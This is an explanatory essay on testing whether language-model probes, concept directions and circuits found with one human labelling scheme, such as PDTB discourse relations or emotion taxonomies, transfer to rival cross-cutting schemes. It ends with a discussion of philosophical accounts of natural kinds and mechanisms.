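# Testing language models' internal concepts against rival human taxonomies

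## How human labels are used to find concepts inside a model

Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its output. For language models, the networks behind chatbots, much of this work starts with texts that people have already sorted, such as stories grouped by the emotion they convey. Researchers feed the texts to the model and look for a pattern in its internal calculations that matches the sorting. But people sort the same texts in incompatible ways, so a pattern found with one set of labels may reflect the choices of the people who made the labels as much as it reflects the model. One way to check is to test the pattern on texts that other people have labelled according to different principles.

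Miao and Kan (2025) illustrate their work in *Discursive Circuits* with the passage "Bob is hungry, so he goes to the canteen". Few linguists would deny that the link between its halves is causal, but they disagree about the exact label. An annotator who follows the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a collection of newspaper articles with some 53,600 annotated items, would label the link Result, which is a type of Cause, which is in turn a type of Contingency. In *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, the step from Cause to Result adds only the direction. The halves of a "so" sentence are numbered in the order they appear, and Result means that the second half gives the effect.

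An annotator who follows Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) also has to judge which half matters more to the writer. The RST site's *Relation Definitions* includes this judgment in its causal relations, as does the version of RST used for GUM, a corpus that Georgetown University students collect and annotate. According to Georgetown University's *What's new in GUM?* (2025), the label is "cause" when the effect is more prominent, and "result" when the cause is. So the label for Bob depends on which half the writer meant to emphasize, and the annotator can only guess that from context.

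| Sentence | Writer's main point | PDTB | RST (GUM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is hungry, so he goes to the canteen. | where Bob goes | Result | cause |
| Bob is hungry, so he goes to the canteen. | Bob's hunger | Result | result |
| Bob goes to the canteen because he is hungry. | where Bob goes | Reason | cause |

The PDTB annotator gives the top two rows one label and the bottom row another. The RST annotator groups the top and bottom rows together and separates the middle one. A taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting texts, and a scheme is a taxonomy together with its annotation rules. Two taxonomies are cross-cutting when each groups cases that the other separates, as these two do. Neither is a finer version of the other, so choosing the more detailed one would not resolve the disagreement.

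### From labels to mechanisms

A language model turns a text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. The numbers at a given layer, for a given text, are the model's activations. Every layer contains attention heads, which weight each earlier word and mix information from those words into the calculation for the current one. At the word "he" in the passage about Bob, some head may give a large weight to "Bob". Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, counts 9,216 heads in GPT-3, a model from 2020, with 96 in each of its 96 layers. Training adjusts all of this to make the model better at predicting the next word, but it doesn't give any component a name such as "causal link". Researchers need labels to name the components afterwards.

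The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a human label from activations. Suppose a researcher has a thousand passages that PDTB annotators have marked as either Result or Contrast. She runs them through the model, records the activations at the tenth layer, and fits a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is positive for Result and negative for Contrast. Then she tests the weights on passages she held out. If the probe labels nine in ten correctly, the activations contain information that separates the two labels.

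Even when a probe predicts the labels well, the model may not use the information, as Millière points out, and a powerful enough probe may have learned the label from memorised examples or superficial patterns. Researchers have controls for both problems, but the probe's weights still come from fitting it to the human labels. If the annotators had used RST, the same model reading the same passages would have produced the same activations, but the researcher would have fitted a different probe to them.

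A direction needs no classifier. It is a vector in the space of activations that a researcher takes to stand for a concept, and the usual recipe is to subtract one average from another. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) does this for 48 emotions, from joy to jealousy. For each emotion a language model wrote three texts for every combination of five registers (diary entry, dialogue and so on) and six settings (at work, in a hospital), which makes 90 texts before filtering. The researchers dropped any text that named its emotion. If m(joy) is the average activation over the joy texts, and m(all) the mean over all 48 emotions, then

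v(joy) = m(joy) − m(all).

No person annotated these texts, but human choices still affect the result, because somebody wrote the list of 48 and the list determines m(all). For example, if activations had only two dimensions, m(joy) might be (4, 1). A list whose mean is (1, 1) would then give a joy direction of (3, 0). A list of mostly pleasant emotions, with a mean of (3, 0), would give a different direction, (1, 1), even though the model and the joy texts are the same.

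In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations at some layer while the model runs, and watches how the output changes. If v(joy) represents joy, adding it while the model continues the story of Bob should make his lunch more cheerful. Millière describes an early related method from 2018, in which Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a sentence called for a singular or a plural verb. Where the model was getting the verb wrong, they adjusted its activations to move the probe's prediction towards the right answer, and the model made fewer mistakes. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because an intervention shows that the activations affect behaviour. However, labels can enter a steering experiment twice, since somebody also has to judge whether the new output is more joyful, often using a questionnaire or a second classifier.

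The most ambitious of these tools is the circuit, a small set of connections inside a model that suffices to reproduce a given behaviour. Miao and Kan looked for circuits in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 with 24 layers. They gave it two possible endings, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed". The first is correct after "Bob is hungry, so" and the second after "Bob is hungry, but". They ran the model on both prompts, then replaced the signal along a connection between two components in the "but" run with the signal from the "so" run. The more this shifted the model's preference between the endings, the more that connection mattered. They estimated these effects from gradients, which was about a thousand times faster than testing every connection in turn. The connections with the largest effects, averaged over many passages with the same PDTB label, form the circuit for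 that label.

To measure how good a circuit is, Miao and Kan use faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit restores:

faithfulness = (score gap with the circuit patched in) ÷ (score gap in the full model).

The gap is the model's score for the ending that fits "so" minus its score for the ending that fits "but". In the full model, the gap averaged about 7 points. If patching the circuit's connections into a "but" run brings the gap to 6.3, the circuit's faithfulness is 90%. Circuits of about 200 connections, roughly 0.2% of the model, reached 90% faithfulness on average across 13 PDTB relations.

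### The test, and what else could explain a pass

A probe, direction or circuit found using human labels may reflect how the model itself represents a concept, or it may partly reflect the labelling scheme used to find it. It might even reflect an annotation artifact, a pattern caused by how people collected or labelled the data. The test for this has three steps.

1. Find a mechanism with texts labelled under taxonomy A.
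2. Freeze it. The probe keeps its weights, the direction its coordinates, the circuit its list of connections.
3. Apply it to texts that people labelled under taxonomy B, and measure how well it does.

Success at the last step is called transfer. Miao and Kan tested their PDTB circuits on RST data from GUM and on data from a third framework, Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT). The SDRT texts are chat logs from players of the board game Catan. With about 200 connections, the PDTB circuits performed nearly as well as circuits that Miao and Kan had found on the new datasets themselves. They conclude that language models may encode a shared representation of discourse relations.

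They may well be right. During training, a model might learn to distinguish endings that follow from "Bob is hungry" from endings that defeat the expectation it raises, because this helps it predict text. PDTB and RST would then be different ways to classify the same distinction. But GPT-2 could not do the task off the shelf, and a version trained only to pick the real next sentence stayed near chance, so Miao and Kan trained it further on half of their PDTB examples, which raised accuracy to 80%. Some of what the circuits contain may have been learned from those examples.

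A simpler explanation is a surface cue, a word or format that predicts the label without requiring the concept. The word "so" predicts a causal label in any framework. In *How compatible are our discourse annotation frameworks?*, Demberg, Torabi Asr and Scholman (2017) compared PDTB and RST labels on the same newspaper articles. They found reasonable agreement where the text contained a connective such as "so" or "because", and low agreement where it did not. Miao and Kan's prompts always contain a connective, and it is the only difference between the two prompts in a pair. A circuit that mostly passes along which connective appeared would therefore have much of the information it needs, whichever scheme the passage came from.

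Scoring a PDTB circuit on RST data requires a mapping, a table that translates each RST label into a PDTB one. Miao and Kan made theirs by hand, and it translates 17 RST relations into nine PDTB ones. Five different RST labels, including "evidence" and "comment", become Reason. The translated label also determines the connective in the prompt, so the mapping removes much of the disagreement between the frameworks before the circuit is tested on any RST passage. The mapping can also produce wrong labels. It translates RST's "cause" as Reason, but in the example about Bob, when the writer's main point is where he goes, an RST annotator chooses "cause" and a PDTB annotator chooses Result. The translation is then wrong unless someone also swaps the two halves of the sentence.

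Some studies openly merge labels from different frameworks before training probes. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) builds a single set of discourse labels for several frameworks and languages, then trains probes on 23 models to predict those labels. This is a sensible way to study whether discourse information generalises across languages, but it cannot show that a model's distinctions hold under a different taxonomy, because the probes are trained on only one set of labels.

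Finally, the mechanism may be useful for nearly any task. Whenever a model must choose between two endings, it needs to look back at the options and copy one of them, and the machinery for this will transfer between any two taxonomies. Miao and Kan checked for this with a circuit unrelated to discourse, which other researchers had found using prompts such as "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to", where the model should answer "John". On the PDTB task, this circuit levelled off at around 50% faithfulness, and it matched or beat the discourse circuits on two of the 13 relations. A transferred circuit therefore has to beat roughly that figure, and comparing it with zero or with randomly picked connections overstates its success.

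These explanations can each account for part of the result. A circuit might restore half of the behaviour through general-purpose mechanisms, a further part by tracking connectives, and only the rest by using a distinction that both frameworks were meant to capture.

### Three claims to keep apart

If a mechanism transfers and researchers have accounted for the cues, the mapping and the general machinery, they can fairly conclude that the model's distinction does not depend on one labelling.

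A probe could transfer perfectly and still read information that has no effect on what the model writes. Millière cites experiments in which Elazar and colleagues erased information about a linguistic feature from a model's activations and measured the damage to its predictions. Features that a probe could decode with high accuracy did not always matter much to those predictions. To show that a distinction affects what the model writes, researchers have to intervene, as they do with steering and circuits, and the effect has to be specific to the distinction rather than a general disruption of the model.

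A much stronger claim is that the distinction is a natural kind, a grouping that reflects the structure of its domain and so supports prediction and explanation in a way that a mere human convention would not. Philosophers disagree about what this takes, but on any account that looks for the structure in the domain itself, evidence from inside a language model is not enough. For example, a researcher might use astronomers' star charts to find a direction for "belongs to Leo" that also works on horoscope columns, even though the two sort their material for quite different purposes. The model might rely on that direction whenever it writes about the night sky. The stars of Leo would still lie at very different distances from the Earth and have little in common beyond the part of the sky in which people see them.

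## Where rival taxonomies agree and where they conflict

A mechanism that works under two taxonomies is surprising only if the taxonomies differ, and many differ less than their labels suggest. By the early 1990s linguists had proposed more than 400 discourse relations, but Demberg and colleagues cite an attempt to sort them into a hierarchy of about 70, which suggests that much of the variety was in names and detail.

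### Five ways to differ

The smallest difference between taxonomies is a different name for the same concept. *Dependency Dialogue Acts* (Cai, King and colleagues, 2023) borrows the relation Precedence from PDTB and renames it "Before" because that is easier to remember. The definition is unchanged, so any probe for one also works for the other.

One scheme can also make finer distinctions than its rival. Cai and colleagues started from SWBD-DAMSL, a scheme for labelling what people do with each utterance in a telephone conversation. They merged eight of its question labels into three and five of its answer labels into one. Anyone who knows the fine label can work out the coarse one, but not the reverse.

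Some taxonomies replace categories with dimensions. An annotator rates how pleasant and how agitated the feeling in a text is, instead of calling the text angry. The two formats may carry much the same information, as "31 degrees" and "hot" do in a weather report, but somebody has to choose the cutoffs that turn ratings into categories.

Cross-cutting taxonomies differ more deeply because each groups cases that the other separates, as PDTB and RST do in the example of Bob and the canteen.

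Finally, the annotators may not be labelling the same things. RST annotators join every part of an article into one tree, while PDTB annotators label individual links, mostly between neighbouring sentences or where there is a connective. RST annotators also treat "a spokesman said" as a segment with its own relation to what he said, which PDTB annotators don't do. Cai and colleagues label the link between an utterance and an earlier one, so the same utterance can answer a question and join in a joke. *Towards Unification of Discourse Annotation Frameworks* (2022) reports that researchers have tried to unify either the relations or the structures, but that nobody yet has a comprehensive approach to both.

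### When one label settles the other

SDRT, the third main framework for discourse, defines relations by what they add to the meaning of a text, whereas RST annotators also judge what the writer wants to emphasize. This leads to a conflict over something as simple as the order of events. Sanders, Demberg and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying dimensions in coherence relations*, show it with four ways of saying that one thing happened before another. With Bob as the subject, they look like this:

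| | RST: Temporal-before | RST: Temporal-after |
|---|---|---|
| SDRT: Narration | Bob ate before he phoned Ann. | After Bob ate, he phoned Ann. |
| SDRT: Precondition | Before he phoned Ann, Bob ate. | Bob phoned Ann after he ate. |

An SDRT annotator chooses Narration when the text mentions the events in the order they happened, and Precondition when it mentions the later event first. An RST annotator identifies the more important event, here the one in the main clause, and asks whether it happened before or after the other. Eating is the main event in both sentences on the left, so they share an RST label even though they mention the events in opposite orders.

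Suppose a researcher has 100 such passages, 25 of each kind. PDTB has its own pair of labels, Precedence and Succession, and on these sentences they line up with RST's exactly. The counts would be:

| | RST: Temporal-before | RST: Temporal-after |
|---|---|---|
| PDTB: Precedence | 50 | 0 |
| PDTB: Succession | 0 | 50 |
| SDRT: Narration | 25 | 25 |
| SDRT: Precondition | 25 | 25 |

The PDTB label determines the RST label. That would still be true if PDTB split Precedence into "minutes before" and "days before", since each finer label would correspond to only one RST label. Someone who knows only the SDRT label can guess the RST label no better than chance.

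Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the PDTB labels and finds that it also predicts the RST labels. This result was almost guaranteed, since even a probe that only detects the word "before" would pass. But a probe that reproduced the SDRT labels perfectly would get exactly half of the RST labels right. Predicting transfer between SDRT and RST is therefore risky, because the labels alone give no reason to expect it.

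A probe with only two possible outputs is very unlikely to do well under both schemes. Suppose it gives one output for Narration and Temporal-before, and the other for Precondition and Temporal-after. On the 50 passages in the top left and bottom right of the first table, every answer is right under both schemes or wrong under both. On the other 50, every answer is right under exactly one. The two accuracies can therefore add up to at most 150%, so a probe that gets 90% of the SDRT labels right can get at most 60% of the RST labels right.

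A circuit's connections may carry several pieces of information at once. Sanders and colleagues point out that the RST label and whether the main clause comes first together determine whether the text follows the order of events. So a circuit that tracks which event happened first could help with both sets of labels, and a successful transfer would be some evidence for such a circuit.

### Emotion

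The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. In 2020, Google researchers and colleagues released GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels, such as admiration and remorse, plus a neutral one. They also published a table that groups the 27 under Ekman's six, with annoyance under anger and nervousness under fear.

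The table treats GoEmotions as a finer version of Ekman's list. It puts twelve labels under joy, including desire and relief, and puts curiosity and confusion under surprise. People who labelled the comments directly with Ekman's six words might well not label a curious question as surprise. The nesting comes from the table, so it might not hold if people annotated the same comments separately with each list.

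James Russell arranged feelings on a circle instead of in a list, positioning each by its valence (how pleasant it is) and its arousal (how activated the person feels). Anger and fear, which Ekman treats as separate emotions, are close together on the circle because both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

Appraisal theorists classify emotions by how certain people are about their situation, who they think is responsible for it, and how much control they think they have. An angry man is usually sure of what happened and who did it, while a frightened man doesn't know what is coming. Sorting by certainty therefore groups anger with joy and fear with hope, while sorting by valence groups anger with fear and joy with hope. A collection with 25 stories about each of these four emotions would fill a two-by-two table of certainty and valence as evenly as the sentences about Bob fill theirs.

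A researcher who wants a risky test in this domain should look for cases where valence and certainty lead to different predictions. Finding that a direction for anger also works for annoyance would be much weaker evidence.

### Morality

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In morality-as-cooperation, Oliver Curry and colleagues start from problems of cooperation instead. Their list leaves out purity as such and has seven items: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly, and respecting property.

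These two cut across each other over family. Consider four people:

| | Foundations: care | Foundations: loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: family | A man nurses his sick brother. | A woman refuses to inform on her brother. |
| Cooperation: group | A volunteer nurses the sick of her village. | A soldier refuses to inform on his unit. |

The Theory of Dyadic Morality, from Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and colleagues, has a single dimension, while the other two taxonomies have lists. It holds that people condemn an act to the extent that they see an agent harming a vulnerable victim. If a man burns a holy book alone at home, a follower of Haidt would call this a violation of purity and add that people can condemn it without thinking of a victim. Gray and Schein would reply that those who condemn it do perceive harm, perhaps to the community or to the man's soul. Better annotation rules would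 not settle this dispute, because it is partly about what people think when they judge an act.

Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as achievement, security and benevolence, describe what people want from life, much of which is not moral. For example, "My career comes first" expresses achievement but fits none of the categories in a list of moral foundations. Any comparison between Schwartz's values and a moral taxonomy therefore covers only the texts to which both apply.

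### Intent

The philosopher John Searle sorted speech acts into five kinds by purpose. Speakers describe the world (assertives), try to get others to do something (directives), commit themselves (commissives), express feelings (expressives), or change a state of affairs by speaking, as when a judge passes sentence (declarations). DAMSL, which computational linguists designed for dialogue in the 1990s, lets annotators record both what a speaker asks of the listener and how the utterance responds to what came before. SWBD-DAMSL adapts it for telephone calls. ISO 24617-2, an international standard, goes further and allows a stretch of speech to have several functions at once.

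Yu and Yu (2019) designed the 23 tags in *MIDAS, A Dialog Act Annotation Scheme for Open-Domain Human-Machine Spoken Conversations* to help a chatbot decide what to do next, and they allow at most two tags per utterance. MIDAS groups direct requests, indirect requests and suggestions, which ISO 24617-2 separates, as commands because the machine should comply in every case. But it divides opinions into appreciation, complaint and general opinion, whereas an ISO annotator would call both "what a great song" and "what an awful song" Inform.

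MIDAS and ISO 24617-2 are therefore cross-cutting by definition, since each groups utterances that the other separates. But they may not give a researcher a risky test. The ISO labels are finer among requests, the MIDAS labels are finer among opinions, and in both groups the finer label largely determines the coarser one. A direction for "command" would probably work on ISO's requests and suggestions for that reason, just as a PDTB probe works on RST's "before" sentences. Whether a test is risky depends on how the particular labels in the experiment overlap, so the researcher needs a table of counts for those labels.

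Annotators can apply two schemes consistently even when the schemes classify the same conversation differently. Two annotators who applied MIDAS to 1,185 segments agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that MIDAS is a clear scheme, but not that another clear scheme would classify the segments the same way.

### Texts that people have annotated twice

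Definitions only show how labels should line up, so Demberg and colleagues checked how they line up in practice, using 385 Wall Street Journal articles that one team had annotated for PDTB and another for RST. For each PDTB relation, their program found the parts of the RST tree that best matched the relation's two halves, and then the RST relation that joined those parts.

Demberg and colleagues could align 5,141 relations this way, or 76%. In most of the rest, the PDTB and RST annotators had divided the text so differently that their labels described different links. Where a PDTB annotator had given two labels, Demberg and colleagues kept whichever was closer to the RST label. Leaving out the unaligned relations and keeping the closer label are both reasonable decisions, but they favour agreement between the taxonomies.

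Even so, the labels matched expectations in just over 70% of cases where the text had a connective, and in under 50% where it did not. Part of the mismatch comes from ordinary inconsistency among human annotators. The RST annotators agreed with each other on about 72% of relation labels, and the PDTB annotators on 80% at the finest level.

With a connective, much depends on how far apart its possible meanings are. "While" can mark either simultaneous events or a contrast, and the two teams almost always read it the same way. "But" can mark a plain contrast ("Bob is hungry, but Ann is full") or a concession, where one half defeats an expectation that the other raises ("Bob is hungry, but he skips lunch"). When Demberg and colleagues tested whether the teams agreed on this distinction for "but", "although" and "however", they found no more agreement than chance would explain, with kappa below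 0.1. Across all connectives, the counts for these labels were:

| | PDTB: Contrast | PDTB: Concession |
|---|---|---|
| RST: Contrast | 160 | 23 |
| RST: Concession | 101 | 53 |

The best guess for the PDTB label is Contrast, whatever the RST label is. This result resembles the even table for SDRT and RST, but it has a different cause. PDTB and RST define contrast and concession in much the same way, but their annotators found the two hard to tell apart and favored different labels. We would learn little about the model from a probe that failed to transfer between these labels, because human annotators also disagree about where the line falls.

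When a passage has no connective, the annotation instructions have a large effect on how it is labelled. PDTB annotators must first think of a connective that would fit, such as "because", and then label the relation, while RST annotators have no such step. The RST team gave 991 of these passages the vague label Elaboration-additional, and the PDTB team labelled 168 of those as Cause. Demberg and colleagues can't say which team was closer to the truth. The missing connective may have led RST annotators to settle for a weak label. Or inserting "because" may have made PDTB annotators see a cause that wasn't there, in which case some of PDTB's causal labels are artifacts of the procedure.

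In other disagreements, both labels are correct because they capture different relations between the same statements. One article claims that the Fuji apple has an outstanding track record, then reports that it went from almost nothing to about half of Japan's market in 15 years. The RST label is Evidence because the figures support the claim, and the PDTB label is Specification because they give its details. Of the 92 passages without a connective that RST annotators labelled Evidence, PDTB annotators labelled 57 as either an example or a restatement (the group that includes Specification), and only 12 as Cause.

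Demberg and colleagues also describe a study of spoken English in which Rehbein and colleagues fixed the segments before anyone chose a label, so differences in segmentation could not explain the disagreements. About 30% of the relations labelled as examples or restatements under PDTB were labelled as causal under a rival scheme. For discourse, these relations are probably the best place to look for a risky test in real text, because one label describes what a sentence adds and the other describes what the same sentence is for.

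### Mappings from definitions and mappings from data

Most mappings between discourse frameworks come from reading the manuals. Bunt and Prasad, in *ISO DR-Core (ISO 24617-8)*, define 20 core relations, such as Cause, Concession and Exemplification, and list their equivalents in other schemes, which they worked out by comparing definitions. ISO (2016) presents the set as a pivot through which a researcher can translate one framework's relations into another's.

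Sanders and colleagues took a different route and broke each relation into properties. "Because" relations are positive and causal, for example, and "although" relations are negative and causal. This mapping, too, comes from the manuals. A third, from a project called OLiA, arranges the labels in a hierarchy of general and specific types. Demberg and colleagues could check all three against the Wall Street Journal articles, and the mappings often contradicted one another:

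| RST label | OLiA | Sanders and colleagues | ISO core relations | PDTB annotators' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antithesis | Contrast | Contrast or Concession | Concession | 73% Contrast, 15% Concession |
| Comparison | no equivalent | Conjunction | Contrast | 63% Contrast, most of the rest Conjunction |

Experts who read the same manuals reached opposite conclusions about Antithesis, and only the articles showed which conclusion was closer to practice. This matters for language model research because Miao and Kan's table for their circuits and the 17 classes in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* are also largely stipulated.

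Sanders and colleagues tested part of their mapping on 4,559 relations from the same articles. The PDTB and RST labels agreed on whether a relation was positive or negative in 78.5% of cases, and in another 12% at least one label did not specify either. Since most relations in these articles are positive, some of that agreement would arise by chance. In 62% of cases, the labels agreed on whether the relation was causal, conditional, temporal or additive.

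They left order out of the test because neither PDTB nor RST records it directly, and they had no SDRT annotations for the articles. The evenly filled table of sentences about Bob therefore rests on definitions and invented examples, and real passages may not divide 25 to a cell. *Parallel Discourse Annotations on a Corpus of Short Texts*, by Stede, Afantenos and colleagues, makes a small-scale check possible by providing both RST and SDRT annotations for 112 short argumentative texts.

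TextLink, a European research network that ran from 2014 to 2018, hoped to create one taxonomy for everybody. According to Demberg and colleagues, this "proved to be inconceivable", and the network adopted the properties proposed by Sanders and colleagues instead.

For emotion, researchers have learned mappings between taxonomies from data. Sven Buechel and Udo Hahn built *EmoBank* (2017), a collection of about 10,000 English sentences that people rated for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the person feels). Some of the sentences were news headlines that other people had already rated for each of Ekman's six emotions. Buechel and Hahn used this overlap to train a program that converts one kind of rating into the other, and it came close to human performance. Dominance presumably helps distinguish anger from fear, which are close together on Russell's circle, since angry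 people tend to feel more in control than frightened ones.

The conversion in this mapping comes entirely from the ratings, although people chose the two formats. The task was also easier than in the discourse mappings, because each headline had a score for every emotion and the program didn't have to pick a single label.

A program can learn to convert between ratings of emotional dimensions, such as valence, and ratings of emotion categories, such as joy, only if the ratings in one format largely determine the ratings in the other. When such a program succeeds, transfer between the two formats becomes a weaker test of a language model's concepts. A researcher who finds a direction for valence in a model and then shows that it separates joy from sadness has therefore made a fairly safe prediction. The researcher would learn more by testing the direction on stories that annotators had sorted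 by certainty.

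## What it would mean for a model's distinction to be a natural kind

Suppose a researcher uses one taxonomy to find a direction for anger in a model, and the direction still works on stories that other people sorted by a taxonomy that cuts across the first. Whether this shows that the model has found a real division depends on what makes a division real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* calls a classification conventional when people, rather than nature, fix its boundaries. Philosophers disagree about how nature could fix a boundary, so the evidence the researcher should look for depends on which account she accepts.

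She also has to say which states the distinction divides. Anger might be a natural kind among people's states, or the model's anger state might be a natural kind among the model's states, even if people have no such unified state. Experiments on activations give direct evidence about the model's states and only indirect evidence about people's.

### Five accounts

Every emerald anyone has examined is green. Nelson Goodman pointed out that they are all also "grue", a word he invented for green things examined before a certain date and blue things not examined by then. If the date is next New Year's Day, the evidence so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they predict different colours for an emerald that a miner digs up in January. In a 1969 essay, W. V. Quine answered that green things form a kind and grue things don't, and that kinds are the groupings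 that support induction. He thought people have an inborn sense of similarity, which natural selection has tuned to useful groupings and which science gradually improves.

By this standard, a model's distinction should keep working on cases unlike the ones used to find it. It counts in the distinction's favour if a probe for Result trained on newspapers also works on chat logs and helps predict things it wasn't trained on, such as how the next sentence begins. If the probe's accuracy falls to chance outside newspapers, it has picked out something more like grue. But training tunes a model's groupings to predict text, so success shows first of all that a grouping is useful for prediction. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a file in the archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, places Quine's problem among those that successful AI must evade rather than solve. People may be able to build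 models while evading the problem, but they have to address it to find out what a model has learned.

Richard Boyd asked why some groupings support induction. Horses tend to have four legs, eat plants and live in groups. A horse can lack one of these traits and still be a horse. The traits go together because horses inherit them from other horses. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) and related papers, Boyd developed the idea of a homeostatic property cluster, a family of properties that tend to occur together, either because some of them favour the others or because an underlying mechanism maintains them.

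A model's anger state would be a natural kind if its properties occurred together and one circuit explained why. For instance, steering with the direction that best detects angry stories would also make the model write angrily, and deleting that direction would worsen its predictions about angry characters. If detecting, steering and deleting each required a different direction, that would be evidence against a single kind. Neither result would show that people's anger has one mechanism.

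For David Lewis, naturalness is a matter of degree. The perfectly natural properties are the ones fundamental physics deals with, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definition in those terms. But the length of a definition depends on which terms a language starts with. Goodman showed that "green" needs a complicated definition in a language that starts from "grue" and a matching word, "bleen". Lewis replies that the world fixes which terms are basic. A single direction is easy to define from a model's activations, so finding one for a distinction shows that the distinction is simple in the model's terms, which may not be the world's. If the model can draw the distinction only with a long list of exceptions, that is weak evidence against the distinction's naturalness, and only to the extent that training pushed the model to represent the domain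 economically.

John Dupré thinks nature has many sets of boundaries. When he first wrote about this, botanists put onions in the lily family because of their flowers. Cooks group onions with celery, which botanists put in another family, and not with lilies. Both groupings reflect real properties of the plants, and each supports its own predictions. Hacking (2007) describes the view in *Natural Kinds* as holding that even the life sciences contain cross-cutting classifications, maybe many.

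If Dupré is right, a failed transfer doesn't show that either taxonomy is unreal. On the sentences about Bob's lunch, a direction that matches SDRT's labels perfectly would fail on RST's even if both distinctions were real and the model used both. But transfer would also fail if one taxonomy were an artifact of its annotation rules. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to study each taxonomy separately, looking for a mechanism behind its labels and testing whether that mechanism predicts anything besides the annotators' choices. If the model can reproduce a taxonomy's labels only by memorising them, that counts against the taxonomy.

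Ian Hacking was more sceptical, and wrote, "There is no such thing as the class of natural kinds." He described a light, sturdy material that matters to police officers because it stops bullets, to canoeists because it survives jagged rocks, and to materials scientists because of its structure. He thought kinds matter to people in too many ways to form one class.

In earlier work, Hacking had argued that classifications of people differ from other classifications because people react to them. Once doctors began to diagnose multiple personality, patients learned what to expect and their symptoms changed, which led doctors to revise the diagnosis. Hacking called this a looping effect. If looping shaped a model's distinction, a direction fitted to texts from the 1970s would fail on texts from the 1990s, and the failures would follow changes in the diagnosis. If the direction worked equally well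 on texts from before and after people adopted the label, looping would be a poor explanation of the distinction.

### Craver's argument about mechanisms

Boyd's account appeals to interpretability researchers because they look for mechanisms. If two capacities have different mechanisms, they seem to be different kinds. Carl Craver's *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* examines this rule using the case of H.M., a patient whose hippocampus was surgically removed on both sides to relieve his epileptic seizures. H.M. could still learn new skills, but he could no longer retain new facts or events. Researchers concluded that the two abilities have distinct mechanisms, and that people had been using "memory" for two different things.

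In "Mechanisms and natural kinds" (2009), Craver argued that we can't use mechanisms to settle what counts as a natural kind without also relying on the investigator's interests. *In Response to Craver* (2016) divides his case into five challenges.

- Any candidate kind is involved in many mechanisms. Investigators who consult different ones will lump or split the same cases differently.
- Two mechanisms are never identical in every detail. Described in full, each is a kind of its own, and a sufficiently abstract description hides real differences. How much detail is right depends on what someone wants to do with the description.
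- A mechanism includes only the parts that are relevant, and Craver asks what they are relevant to. His answer is the phenomenon that someone wants to predict, explain or control.
- Scientists define kinds by the properties that figure in *important* causal generalisations, and importance depends on people's aims. Without that word, there would be far more kinds than any science would care to study.
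- Boyd wanted categories to accommodate the causal structure of the world. If this means that present categories already do, the history of discarded ones such as phlogiston refutes it. If a rough fit is enough, people decide how rough.

Craver concludes that the causes are real and that two scientists who classify differently may both describe them correctly, but that neither can use mechanisms alone to show that the other's classification is wrong.

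Francken, Slors and Craver (2022) describe a circular problem in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*. To learn whether two tasks measure the same capacity, researchers check whether the tasks engage the same mechanism. But they find the mechanism by comparing what happens during a task with what happens during a control task, so they have to choose the tasks before they know the mechanism. Francken, Slors and Craver illustrate the difficulty of drawing a mechanism's boundary by asking whether an electromagnet's power source is part of the magnet. The magnet won't attract iron without power, but one could equally call the power a background condition.

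### Where a circuit begins and ends

The discourse circuits that Miao and Kan found in GPT-2 involve the same choices.

1. **The researcher chooses what to explain.** Miao and Kan contrasted runs with "so" and runs with "but". A connection that does the same work in both runs has no effect when they swap its signal, so it stays outside the circuit even if the model couldn't answer without it. If they had compared "so" with "because" instead, connections that respond to any causal connective would have tended to drop out.
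2. **She chooses a threshold.** Suppose the circuits for Result and Reason have the same 100 strongest connections, which restore 80% of the model's behaviour. The next 100 are entirely different and bring each circuit to 90%. At a threshold of 80% there is one circuit. At 90% there are two, which share half of their connections.
3. **She chooses a level of detail.** Two circuits with no connection in common might still carry out the same steps, such as finding the connective and raising the score of the ending that fits it. Described this way, they are the same mechanism.
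4. **She lumps or splits.** If she wants to know how the model handles causes in general, she has reason to count Result and Reason as one. If she wants to correct its mistakes with "because" and leave "so" alone, she has reason to count two.

Suppose a researcher uses PDTB to help identify a circuit, then tests that circuit on RST. The result depends on real connections, but her choice of which connections to test depended partly on PDTB, so the circuit doesn't provide a neutral comparison of PDTB and RST.

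Craver doesn't think this makes the search pointless. Francken and colleagues argue that the circle isn't vicious, because researchers don't have to return to the tasks they started with. They describe experiments on how expectations help people to see. Results with one set of images suggested that the brain suppresses what it expects, while results with another suggested sharpening. A third experiment, in which sounds signalled which pattern to expect, favours sharpening for now. Researchers could check a discourse circuit in a similar way, using a task that neither framework's annotators designed, such as summarising a story.

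The best realist reply comes from de Canson's defence of disease categories, *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*. People choose among nested categories according to their interests, but which categories are available to them depends on the mechanisms that exist in the world. In multiple sclerosis, for example, immune cells damage the sheath around nerve fibres. In the relapsing-remitting form the body repairs some of the damage, and in the primary-progressive form it doesn't. Whether these are two diseases or one depends on the level of description, and doctors treat them as one or two according to what they need. But no one could make a disease out of multiple sclerosis and heart disease together, because no mechanism underlies those two and nothing else.

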